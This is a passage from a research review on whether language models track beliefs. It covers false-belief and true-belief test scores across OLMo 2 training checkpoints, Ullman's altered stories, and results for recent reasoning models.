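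The second point is also weaker than it looks. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work from 2017 and 2018 that used question sets based on classic false-belief tests with earlier kinds of neural network. Simple shortcuts could solve many of the questions, so this work did not show how to build a general theory of mind. But a developer who wanted better scores on false-belief tests could have started from these question sets.

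### What "spontaneous" can still mean

Kosinski's by-product claim could be true even if tuning helps. OpenAI's stated goal in tuning was to make the models follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If training on ordinary text had already given the models an ability to track beliefs, and tuning brought it out, that ability could have developed without anyone aiming for it at either stage.

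Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication, much as other people reward children for it. A helpful answer takes into account what the other person knows and wants, so human raters may favour models that are good at this, even if the raters never think about theory of mind. The ability would still be unplanned, but it would be strange to call it "spontaneous" if raters had repeatedly rewarded it.

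Kosinski's third premise is therefore too narrow. It says that improving language skill caused the rise, which fits the step to text-davinci-002 fairly well, fits the step to text-davinci-003 poorly, and can't be tested outside OpenAI for GPT-4. A more defensible version is that the rise came from training for goals other than theory of mind, whether through prediction, code, demonstrations or human ratings. Nothing published about the GPT models contradicts this version, but only OpenAI's training records could confirm it.

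## False-belief scores followed through training

OpenAI has not published the checkpoints or training data of its GPT models, so nobody outside the company can track how one of them changes during training. Outsiders can do this with the OLMo 2 models because their developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes its models' parameters, training text, code and checkpoints. OLMo 2 comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

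In 2026, two teams followed false-belief scores through OLMo 2's training. Both used the 192 passages by Trott and colleagues, in which someone moves an object while another character either watches or misses the move. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn tested 17 open models, then 50 evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints of each OLMo 2 size. Rivière, Jones and Trott compared three sizes of OLMo 2 with four sizes of an older family, Pythia, in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*.

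### Grammar first

The passages were online, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked whether OLMo 2's training text contained them. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Its index listed seven links to pages that host the passages, but the saved copies of those pages did not include them. The team also searched 437,000 post-training examples for the exact wording of the stories and questions, and found no matches.

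They did not search the whole pretraining text, so they could have missed a copy on another website. They also searched only for copies of these passages, and the training text very probably includes other false-belief stories, as Kosinski would expect.

The team measured OLMo 2's grammar with BLiMP, which tests 67 grammatical phenomena using pairs of nearly identical sentences. The model passed 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens, but did not score above chance on the false-belief passages until 12.5%. (An appendix gives 25 billion and 300 billion tokens instead, which would be about 0.6% and 8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Grammar comes first by a wide margin either way.) The grammar score then stayed stable, while the false-belief score kept fluctuating.

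So good grammar is not enough for belief tracking. But grammar is only one part of language skill, and a model can keep improving at predicting text long after its BLiMP score levels off. The result therefore rules out only a very narrow version of Kosinski's third premise.

### Size and text together

Rivière and colleagues chose Pythia because it was trained on much less text than OLMo 2. The four Pythia models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The three OLMo 2 models were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens in the main part of their pretraining.

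Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. The OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, but only late in pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough training text to score above chance.

Among the 41 finished models in the earlier study, the amount of training text had no significant effect, but differences between families could have hidden one. Following a single model through training avoids this problem. OLMo 2 13B performed at chance early in training, when it already had all its parameters, so its later improvement must have come from further training. The comparison with Pythia is weaker evidence, because the two families differ in the kind of training text as well as the amount.

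The Pythia models performed at chance overall, but not necessarily by guessing. Averaged over its checkpoints, the largest one got 64% of the true-belief passages right and 34% of the false-belief passages. It tended to name the place where the object really was, as three-year-olds do.

Rivière and colleagues also tested the models on the facts of each story, using new final sentences about where the object started, where it ended up, who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second. OLMo 2 13B learned to answer most of these before it did well on the belief questions, and it answered them more accurately. One would expect this order if a model infers what characters believe from what happened to them.

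The exception was the question of who put the object in its original location. If Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, the model should answer "Sean". It favoured "Anna" throughout pretraining, even when the question was reworded. Sean knows about the box because he put the book there, so the model was predicting where he would look without using a complete and consistent picture of the scene.

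### Four sizes, four kinds of passage

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report each OLMo 2 model's accuracy at the end of pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Each percentage below is based on 48 passages, except those in the last row, which are based on all 192.

| What the character saw | Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move (false belief) | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
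| Missed the move (false belief) | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Watched the move (true belief) | "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Watched the move (true belief) | "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Mean of all four | | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

Scores on false-belief stories with "thinks" (first row) rise from well below chance to nearly perfect, mostly between 1B and 13B. As they rise from 56% to 94%, scores on true-belief stories with the same wording (third row) fall from 69% to 19%. Someone who used only the false-belief stories with "thinks" could naturally say that theory of mind had emerged, but the mean of all four rows rises by only 6, 7 and 9 points from one model to the next.

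The old place is the right answer to a false-belief passage and the wrong answer to a true-belief one. With "thinks", the 7B model named the old place in 56% of the stories where the character had missed the move and 31% of those where the character had watched it. The 13B model named it much more often in both cases, at 94% and 81%. The next table shows how many percentage points more often each model named the old place when the character had missed the move than when the character had watched it.

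| Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |
| "goes to get" | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |

With "thinks", the 13B model's answers depended less on what the character knew than the 7B model's did, although its false-belief score was 38 points higher. With "goes to get", they depended far more on what the character knew, apparently jumping from 4 to 44 points. The overall mean rose gradually because it combines the drop with "thinks" and the jump with "goes to get".

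Even that jump may come from the scoring. The 7B model named the new place in 94 of the 96 passages that used "goes to get". A preference that strong could keep any sensitivity to what the character knew from showing in its answers.

For example, suppose that a model's log-odds for the old place are always 2 higher when the character misses the move. Three successive models have log-odds of −3, −1 and +1 in true-belief stories, and −1, +1 and +3 in false-belief stories. The first always names the new place, the second gets every story right, and the third always names the old place. Overall accuracy goes from 50% to 100% and back to 50%, while sensitivity to the character's knowledge stays the same. We would need the log-odds to tell whether something similar happened between 7B and 13B.

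The apparently steady rise in the mean also needs some caution. The first step in model size multiplies the number of parameters by seven, and the next two multiply it by about two and about two and a half, so the rise gets steeper relative to size. Ai2 also trained the larger models on more text, with about 6 trillion tokens for the largest. With 192 passages per model, a difference of less than about ten points between two means could easily be chance, so the total rise of 21 points is clear but its shape is not.

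Trott's team had ranked the 13B model above the 32B model. The order may have changed because the team tested finished models, or because it calculated word probabilities a little differently.

### Why "thinks" misleads

Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is mistaken or uncertain. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" is a natural thing to say if the speaker doubts it or knows that Bo stayed at home. A speaker who knew that Bo had gone would more likely say "Alex knows". A model trained to predict text can learn this association. In the test, "Sean thinks the book is in the" then makes the model more likely to name the place where the book is not.

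Across 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the word "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief passages and lowered it on true-belief ones. Accuracy on true-belief passages also fell as models grew. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by altering the activity inside one of the models. In OLMo 2, the pattern appeared during pretraining, so instruction tuning did not create it. Adults reading the same passages show a similar bias, so part of the pattern may reflect good knowledge of English.

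The verb cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy on true-belief passages with "goes to get" also fell, from 100% at 7B to 75% at 32B. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned how such stories usually go. When someone puts an object away and somebody else moves it, the point of the story is nearly always that the first person is wrong about where it is.

Two training experiments could test these explanations. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* suggests training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and comparing their performance. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest leaving the classic false-belief stories out of the training text. If a model trained without those stories still predicted that the character would be wrong, it could not have learned this from them.

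Children go through something similar. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) explain in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* that children under four usually pass true-belief tasks and fail false-belief ones. Once they start to pass the false-belief tasks, they begin to fail the true-belief ones, and they pass both only from about age eight to ten.

One explanation is that four-year-olds don't yet reason about beliefs. They use a simpler rule, that people who can't see something don't know about it, and people who don't know get it wrong. In most true-belief stories, the character watches the object being moved, leaves and comes back. The object is then out of sight, so the rule wrongly predicts that the character will look in the wrong place. The rival explanation is that the question confuses children. It's obvious where the character will look, so a child may suspect a trick and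 search for some way the character could be mistaken.

Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven with modified true-belief tasks. The children passed both kinds of task, even when the simpler rule should have made them fail. This result favours the second explanation. The dispute continues in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to a critic.

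Both explanations could apply to language models. In Trott's true-belief passages, the character also watches the move, goes away and returns, so a model using the simpler rule would fail them. A model might also have learned that people seldom ask about beliefs unless somebody is wrong. But the children differed from OLMo 2 13B. In earlier experiments, children did much better at true-belief questions when the same story included a second character with a false belief, because the question then had an obvious point.

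Rivière and colleagues tested the model on almost the same arrangement. They kept the 192 passages but asked about the character who moves the object and therefore always knows where it is. When the final sentence used "thinks", the 13B model wrongly favoured the old place. It also gave the old place more probability if the other character had missed the move. The contrast that helps children made the model worse, as if it had applied one character's false belief to the other. This is evidence that not all the model's true-belief errors are reasonable reactions to an odd question.

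### The late crossings in the 13B model

Judging by accuracy, OLMo 2 13B acquired its bias suddenly. Near the end of the main part of pretraining, its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" fell abruptly below 50%. At about the same time, its accuracy on false-belief passages without "thinks" rose abruptly to slightly above 50%. Plotted alone, that rise would look like the moment when the model began to understand false belief.

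Both changes were towards the old place, so a general shift in the model's preference would explain both. Better belief tracking would explain the improvement on false beliefs, but not why the model began to fail when the character had watched the move.

Rivière and colleagues plotted the log-odds as well as accuracy, and they describe sudden shifts in these too, late in training. That would mean the preference itself shifted suddenly, rather than moving gradually across zero and looking sudden only because answers are scored right or wrong. But they sampled checkpoints at roughly equal ratios of training text, so the gaps between checkpoints grow as training goes on. If each checkpoint had seen twice as much text as the one before, the last step would cover 2.5 of the model's 5 trillion tokens, and a change spread over that half of training would show up as a single step.

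Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the 13B model at 50 evenly spaced checkpoints, about once every 100 billion tokens, which is often enough to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise. But their graphs show accuracy, which can hide a steady drift in log-odds. Most of these graphs also use a milder version of Kosinski's all-or-nothing rule, counting an answer as correct only if the model gets both wordings of the passage right. By that score, the 13B model can get at most 19% on true beliefs at the end of pretraining, although it got 90% of them right when the wording was "goes to get".

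When they tested every available checkpoint of the 7B model, they also found that scores varied considerably from one to the next. A sharp change between two checkpoints may therefore be partly noise, and it would count as a jump only if scores were consistent across several checkpoints on each side.

One team published log-odds at widely spaced late checkpoints, and the other published accuracy at closely spaced ones. Measuring log-odds at the closely spaced checkpoints would probably settle the matter. The passages and checkpoints are public, and running all 192 passages takes about fifteen minutes even for the largest models.

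### Before and after post-training

The scores in the table come from models that had only learned to predict text. At that stage, the 32B model got 73% of a balanced set of passages right, which it could not have done by always naming the old place or always naming the new one. This partial ability is some of the best evidence for Kosinski's by-product claim, since no one had yet trained the model to follow instructions or please a user.

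Ai2 then trained the models further in three main stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, used examples of good answers, about 939,000 for the 7B and 13B models according to *mSFT* (2026). The second, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The third was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Ai2 published the model after each stage.

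Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the first two stages improved false-belief accuracy somewhat in the smaller models. The effect was smallest in the 32B model, which had little room to improve. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model's accuracy improved markedly on false beliefs without "thinks" but hardly changed on those with it.

True-belief accuracy mostly stayed the same or got worse after post-training. It dropped clearly in the 32B model, and also in the 1B model on passages without "thinks". If the test used only false-belief stories, these losses would not show up, and post-training would seem only to improve accuracy.

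Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning rewards models for considering other people's perspectives. If so, it should help with both true and false beliefs. In the wider comparison of 17 models, instruction-tuned versions did better than base models overall and on false beliefs without the word "thinks", one of the hard cases. This gives the suggestion some support, but OLMo 2's losses on true beliefs count against it.

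Versions trained for long written reasoning did worse than base models on that hard case, and the word "thinks" affected their answers more strongly. But there were only a few such models, and the test measured the probability of the next word straight after the story, so they couldn't write out their reasoning first as they normally do. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would do in ordinary use.

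Other comparisons of models before and after tuning are also mixed. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found that post-training improved reading comprehension in open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, but tended to lower accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind tasks. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* reports that the chat versions of Llama 2 tended to be worse than the base models at predicting what another agent would do, but better at choosing their own actions in response. General post-training therefore does not reliably improve theory of mind, and its effect depends on the model and the test.

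Training directly on theory-of-mind questions can have a much larger effect. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), reinforcement learning on such questions raised the score of a model with only half a billion parameters from 24% to 86% on fourth-order questions. These ask what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. The training questions went only up to the third order.

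This makes Pang and colleagues' objection more plausible, since it shows that developers can produce a steep rise without making a model larger. It does not show that OpenAI did so. A high score after such training also does not prove that a model tracks beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that several popular theory-of-mind tests allow shortcuts, and that reinforcement learning gave reliable improvements only when the training questions did not allow them.

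### How close OLMo 2 is to the GPT models

OLMo 2 32B compares well with the models Kosinski studied on general tests. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that the post-trained model beat GPT-3.5-turbo and the later GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. In Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, one of the model's developers calls it comparable to the original GPT-4.

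On false belief, the evidence puts it nearer to GPT-3.5. At the end of pretraining it got 73% of Trott's passages right, almost the same as davinci-002's 74.5%. Neither team tested GPT-4 on these passages or OLMo 2 on Kosinski's stories, but the table allows a rough estimate. Each of Kosinski's final tasks has two false-belief prompts and six true-belief prompts, all without "thinks", and eight prompts about facts. Suppose that OLMo 2 32B got all the facts right, did as well on his stories as on Trott's, and made its errors independently. It would then solve

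0.83² × 0.75⁶ ≈ 12%

of the tasks. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 13B model, 1% for the 1B model and almost nothing for the 7B model. These scores are in the range of davinci-002 (at most 5%) and davinci-003 (20%), far below GPT-4's 75%. They also include a leap from almost nothing to 15% between 7B and 13B, a step over which the balanced mean rose by only 7 points.

The estimate could be far off, because the stories differ and post-training might change the result in either direction. But it suggests that OLMo 2 is a reasonable stand-in for the models Kosinski based his claim on in February 2023, and a poor one for GPT-4, which the claim now depends on. OLMo 2 also reached its scores with far fewer parameters than outsiders estimate for davinci-002, so the size at which its answers changed is weak evidence of the size at which a GPT model's would have changed.

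A larger open model could narrow the gap. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, and its developers also publish their training data, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested only its finished versions.

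## Whether passing the test shows belief tracking

A model's score can rise sharply without any gain in belief tracking, as OLMo 2's did on false-belief passages containing the word "thinks". Belief tracking can also improve for a long time without raising a score that gives no partial credit.

Knowing how fast the scores rose would therefore not settle the fourth premise, which is that a model that passes the tasks is tracking the characters' beliefs. The main rival explanation is that the model has learned how such stories usually go. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have changed the stories so that the usual answer is wrong.

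### The transparent bag

Within weeks of the first version of Kosinski's paper, Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman rewrote the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each for *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*.

In one version of the test, a clear plastic bag labeled "chocolate" holds popcorn and no chocolate. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. She can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't mislead her. But when davinci-003 had to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

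The table shows all eight alterations, with the probability that davinci-003 gave to the answer from the original story, which no longer fits.

| Change to the story | Explicit cue ("believes", "thinks") | Implicit cue |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
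| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Davinci-003 favoured the wrong answer in fifteen of the sixteen cases. The exception was the transparent bag with the implicit cue, where "popcorn" led by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a failure there too, with "chocolate" ahead, but later traced it to an extra space he had typed between two sentences.

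The explicit cue produced the larger error in all eight stories, as one would expect if the model associates "thinks" and "believes" with being wrong. That association can't explain all the errors, because the model also failed seven of the eight stories without the cue.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a long list of successes. Suppose a machine gets a hundred sums like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. The failure suggests that it memorised the small products and never learned a method, so it would be silly to average the results and say it multiplies with 99% accuracy. Ullman also thinks researchers should presume that a model has no theory of mind until there is compelling evidence that it does, because people are prone to see minds where there are none.

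Kosinski objects that Ullman picked two stories out of forty, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. He also argues that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. In his analogy, the tasks a model fails are white swans and the tasks it solves are black ones, and seeing many white swans doesn't show that there are no black ones.

The two disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. Failures on other stories hardly matter to the claim that a model sometimes answers by tracking beliefs. Even a few failures count heavily against the claim that it has a general ability, which is what "theory of mind" normally means, but only if the altered stories require nothing else that the model might lack. For example, a pupil who gets 213 × 261 wrong may understand multiplication but have trouble with carrying.

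### Ullman's alterations on more stories

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) answered the complaint about numbers in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from his owner.) They ran 15 models on six sets of social-reasoning tests. For one set, they took Kosinski's forty stories and wrote up to four altered versions of each, following Ullman. With the originals and some true-belief versions, the set had 183 examples.

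GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on the original transfer stories. It got 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

Davinci-002, an older and generally weaker model, did better on the last three versions, scoring 93.8%, 66.7% and 71.4%. Each percentage comes from a small group of stories, because only 73 transfer examples were split among five categories. Scores of 67% and 71% are also not far from the 50% expected from guessing between two places, so davinci-002 may not have consistently favored either place.

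GPT-4's scores of zero are more informative, because a model that guessed would get some answers right. GPT-4 was probably giving the answer that fits the standard story, although Shapira and colleagues mention that the newer models sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above". If GPT-4 was giving the standard answer, part of what improved between davinci-002 and GPT-4 was familiarity with the plot.

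They suggest two reasons why newer models might make this mistake. People seldom write down what is obvious, such as a character seeing what is in front of him, so a model trained on their writing learns to expect surprises. Developers also train chat models to be cooperative, so a model may assume that every detail in a story, such as a label, has some effect. Under either explanation, the mistake could come from wrong expectations about storytellers rather than an inability to track beliefs.

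Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models have some theory-of-mind abilities but not robust ones. They also conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task lacks the general ability, a standard so strict that people might not meet it either.

### What the true-belief controls answer

Kosinski replied to his critics mainly by adding the true-belief controls. With these included, davinci-003 solved only 20% of the tasks, so Ullman was largely right about the model he tested. GPT-4 still solved 75%, which it could not have done by always predicting that the character is mistaken.

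One of Kosinski's controls is almost the same as one of Ullman's alterations. In Ullman's version, a friend tells Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and davinci-003 gave "popcorn" a probability of 2%. In Kosinski's version, a cousin tells her, and GPT-4 answered "popcorn" in 99.6% of 1,000 trials.

However, Ullman's and Kosinski's stories present the information in different orders. In Ullman's popcorn story, the friend speaks before Sam finds the bag, so the misleading label comes last. In Kosinski's, the cousin phones after Sam has read the label, so the correction comes last. In the cat stories, too, Mark calls before moving the cat in Ullman's version and afterwards in Kosinski's. The order probably matters, because Ullman noticed that davinci-003 was much more likely to go wrong when a character read the label at the end of the story. GPT-4 also went wrong most often in the only popcorn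 control where a misleading label comes last, in which Sam opens the bag before reading the label. Moving the cousin's call to the start of the story would show how much of GPT-4's success depended on the order.

The controls also help explain how GPT-4 could score 75% in one study and 0% on parts of another. Kosinski's characters learn the truth when they watch the move, look inside the bag or hear about it. They never learn it just by walking into a room where the object is in plain view, but the stories with transparent containers and the cat on the box depend on that. A model could do well on the first kind of story and still fail every story of the second kind.

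Kosinski has one more piece of evidence for belief tracking. Asked only to complete "The cat jumps out of the", GPT-4 answered "box" and added that John was surprised because he had expected to find the cat in the basket. But such stories usually end with a surprised owner, so a model that had learned only the plot might write the same thing.

### Transparency, and how people do

Perhaps the models understand belief but not that people can see through clear plastic. Kosinski compares davinci-003's trouble with transparent containers to a famous flaw in an intelligence test, where some poor children got a question wrong because they had never come across the word "regatta".

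Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this kind of explanation by changing the transparent-bag story a little at a time. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This gap in common sense about seeing is closely related to theory of mind, since working out what people know requires working out what they can see. But a model with this gap might still track beliefs well once it knew what each character had seen.

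The explanation covers only some of the alterations. A reader doesn't need to know about plastic to realise that Sam isn't fooled by a label she wrote herself, or that Mark knows where he put the cat.

Ullman called his alterations trivial because he assumed people would have no trouble with them. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The GPT models did badly on the altered stories, as in the earlier studies, but the 757 people who tried them also failed half of the variations. People have a theory of mind, so failing those items cannot show that someone lacks one. The models still did significantly worse than people on these stories, as *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* points out in a footnote, and that gap still needs explaining.

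### A perfect score and a poor one, both misleading

The altered stories were a side study. In the main study, Strachan and colleagues gave five kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They ran every test on each model in 15 separate sessions. A total of 1,907 people took part, including those in the follow-up experiments.

People and models made almost no mistakes on the standard false-belief stories, even when the stories were new. LLaMA2-70B did as well as the others on them, but it scored below people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters say things they don't literally mean. The standard stories had become too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

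The test of faux pas, or social blunders, produced a stranger result. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits and calls them horrible. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, as it is for every story in the test. GPT-4 scored below people and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong, but LLaMA2-70B outscored people, with perfect scores in all but one session.

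When the GPT models made mistakes, they correctly identified that Jill would feel hurt but answered that the story didn't contain enough information to tell what Lisa knew. They answered that the speaker had known in only two of 349 responses. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models couldn't infer what the speaker knew, could generate the right answer but couldn't choose between it and the alternatives, or could identify the likeliest answer but were too cautious to commit to it.

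To decide between these explanations, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every answer right, and GPT-3.5 improved greatly, which fits the third explanation. A further experiment varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and showed that LLaMA2-70B's lead did not reflect better tracking of what the speaker knew. The model seems to have generally assumed that people don't know things, which earns full marks on a test where the correct answer is always no.

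On the same test, the model with the perfect score had probably inferred little about the speaker, while a model with a poor score had made the right inference but hadn't given it as a definite answer. A model can also pass false-belief stories without tracking beliefs if there are no true-belief controls. Kosinski's sentence completions make it less likely that a model fails only because it doesn't give a definite answer.

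### The exchange in PNAS

People who study animal behaviour often follow Morgan's canon, a rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. In a July 2025 letter about Kosinski's article, Pang and colleagues call for the same caution with language models. They think learned associations could be enough to pass Kosinski's tasks.

They also propose a test for whether developers trained a model to solve false-belief tasks. Such a model should attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles the standard task, even if the container is transparent and the character can see what is inside. The idea comes from an experiment on whether chimpanzees can use their own experience to work out what a competitor can see.

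Stories with transparent containers are a good test of whether a model has learned the false-belief plot, but they can't show whether a developer trained it for these tasks. GPT-4 got 0% on the transfer versions, as a model trained for the purpose might. But OLMo 2 made the same sort of mistake after pretraining alone, so ordinary text seems to be enough to produce a bias toward false-belief answers. A developer who did train a model for these tasks might well include true-belief stories, which would reduce the bias.

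In his article, Kosinski had already used controls to address the suggestion that models rely on associations. These controls guard against simple patterns such as repeating the label, but Pang and colleagues want tasks that differ from published ones in their whole structure, not just in their names and objects.

### Recent models

Ullman worried that later models would learn from his alterations if he published them, which would spoil the test. To avoid this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new story for each kind of alteration. They tested models from 2025, most of them reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They tested Claude both with and without this step.

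The scores below include partial credit. The third column combines ten questions from five altered stories, and the last two columns cover the alterations on which the models did worst.

| Model | Sally–Anne | Second-order Sally–Anne | Five altered stories | Transparent containers (transfer) | "On" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
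| Claude, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 100% | 67% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The five models had little trouble with most of the alterations that davinci-003 failed. All five did well when a trusted friend had told the character the truth, and those that reasoned before answering were nearly always correct when the box was transparent but had a misleading label. GPT-5's only zero in the third column came from a question about which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign, and the story doesn't give enough information to answer it.

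When Claude answered without reasoning, its mistakes were often easy to correct. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. Asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps models use an ability they already have more reliably, rather than giving them a new one. That is plausible, but asking "why?" may also hint that the first answer was wrong.

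I would not put much weight on the apparent failures in the last two columns. In the final column's story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. The expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. But in Ullman's version the returning character looks around the room, and the new story leaves that out, so a careful reader could answer that Adu will go to the chest. The study also used only one story of each kind and did not test people for comparison.

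De Haan and colleagues reprint a larger and more worrying set of results from another team. The results come from a test based on Sally–Anne stories, which scores false and true beliefs separately. OpenAI's o3-mini can do more or less reasoning before it answers.

| Reasoning effort, o3-mini | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
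| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief questions and much worse on true-belief ones, while its average score stayed the same. It attributed false beliefs more often but was no better at telling which characters held them, so its false-belief score alone would give a misleading impression of improvement. The larger o1 model had a similar bias, scoring 97% on false beliefs and 49% on true ones at high reasoning effort, but more reasoning improved its true-belief score.

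The bias doesn't appear on every test. In *OmniToM* (2026), models decide whether story characters' beliefs are true, false or impossible to judge. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse on the false beliefs than on the true ones. GPT-5 correctly classified about 61% of the false beliefs and 85% of the true ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 86% and 94%.

Other recent tests require a model to use information about beliefs to reach a goal. In *EnactToM* (2026), models have to coordinate with others in a simulated environment, and several are much better at answering direct questions about beliefs than at completing tasks that depend on them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reverses the Sally–Anne story by having the player create the false belief. To mislead Olivia about a laptop, for instance, the player can let her see it in the break room, send her to the cafeteria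 and then move it. Tests like these come closer to the new structures that Pang and colleagues asked for, because a model can't get the answer from the familiar plot.

Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so some of the failures may already be out of date.

### Same answers, different methods

If a future model passed every altered story, we would again face Kosinski's original dilemma of concluding either that the model has a theory of mind or that the tests don't measure theory of mind, even in children. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman, explains why there is a third option.

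Their example is the mirror test. Experimenters put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for animals and children, who have no such mechanism.

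Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore separate two questions. When people watch someone act, they infer what that person believes or wants. The first question is whether a model reaches the same conclusions from the same actions, and the second is whether it uses the same computation to get from actions to conclusions. Both sides can be right if, as Hu and colleagues think, most positive claims about models concern the first question and most negative claims, which are based on altered stories, concern the second.

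Giving the right answer also differs from predicting how people will answer. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice puts her violin in the blue one of four containers. While Alice is out, her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Models had to predict how people would respond. The human figure for the blue container was between 59% and 71%, depending on the version, but GPT-5 predicted 80–85%. In about half of its written reasoning, GPT-5 referred to published findings on false-belief tasks, most of which used only two containers. Its predictions therefore relied partly on published psychology research, which most people would not use to answer.

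Hu, Sosa and Ullman would rather test whether a model uses the same computation as people than whether it gives the same answers, but psychologists don't agree on what computation people use. People may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, simulate what they would do themselves, or judge directly from visible cues.

Kosinski's fourth premise doesn't require a model to track beliefs the way humans do. The model would need to keep a separate record of what each character believes, update it when that character sees or hears something, and use it to predict what the character will do. Behaviour can provide evidence of this, because each new kind of altered test that a model passes rules out some shortcuts. However, a large enough collection of shortcuts could in principle pass them all.

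### When each version of the ability appeared

Language models first succeeded on standard false-belief stories. Davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of Kosinski's original tasks, and within about a year and a half Strachan and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B made almost no mistakes on stories of this type. These results are poor evidence of belief tracking, since davinci-003 lost most of its score when controls were added.

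GPT-4, in 2023, was the first language model to pass false-belief tests that included controls. This is the strongest version of Kosinski's claim that the evidence supports. The result makes some real belief tracking likely, at least in stories that state what the character saw or heard.

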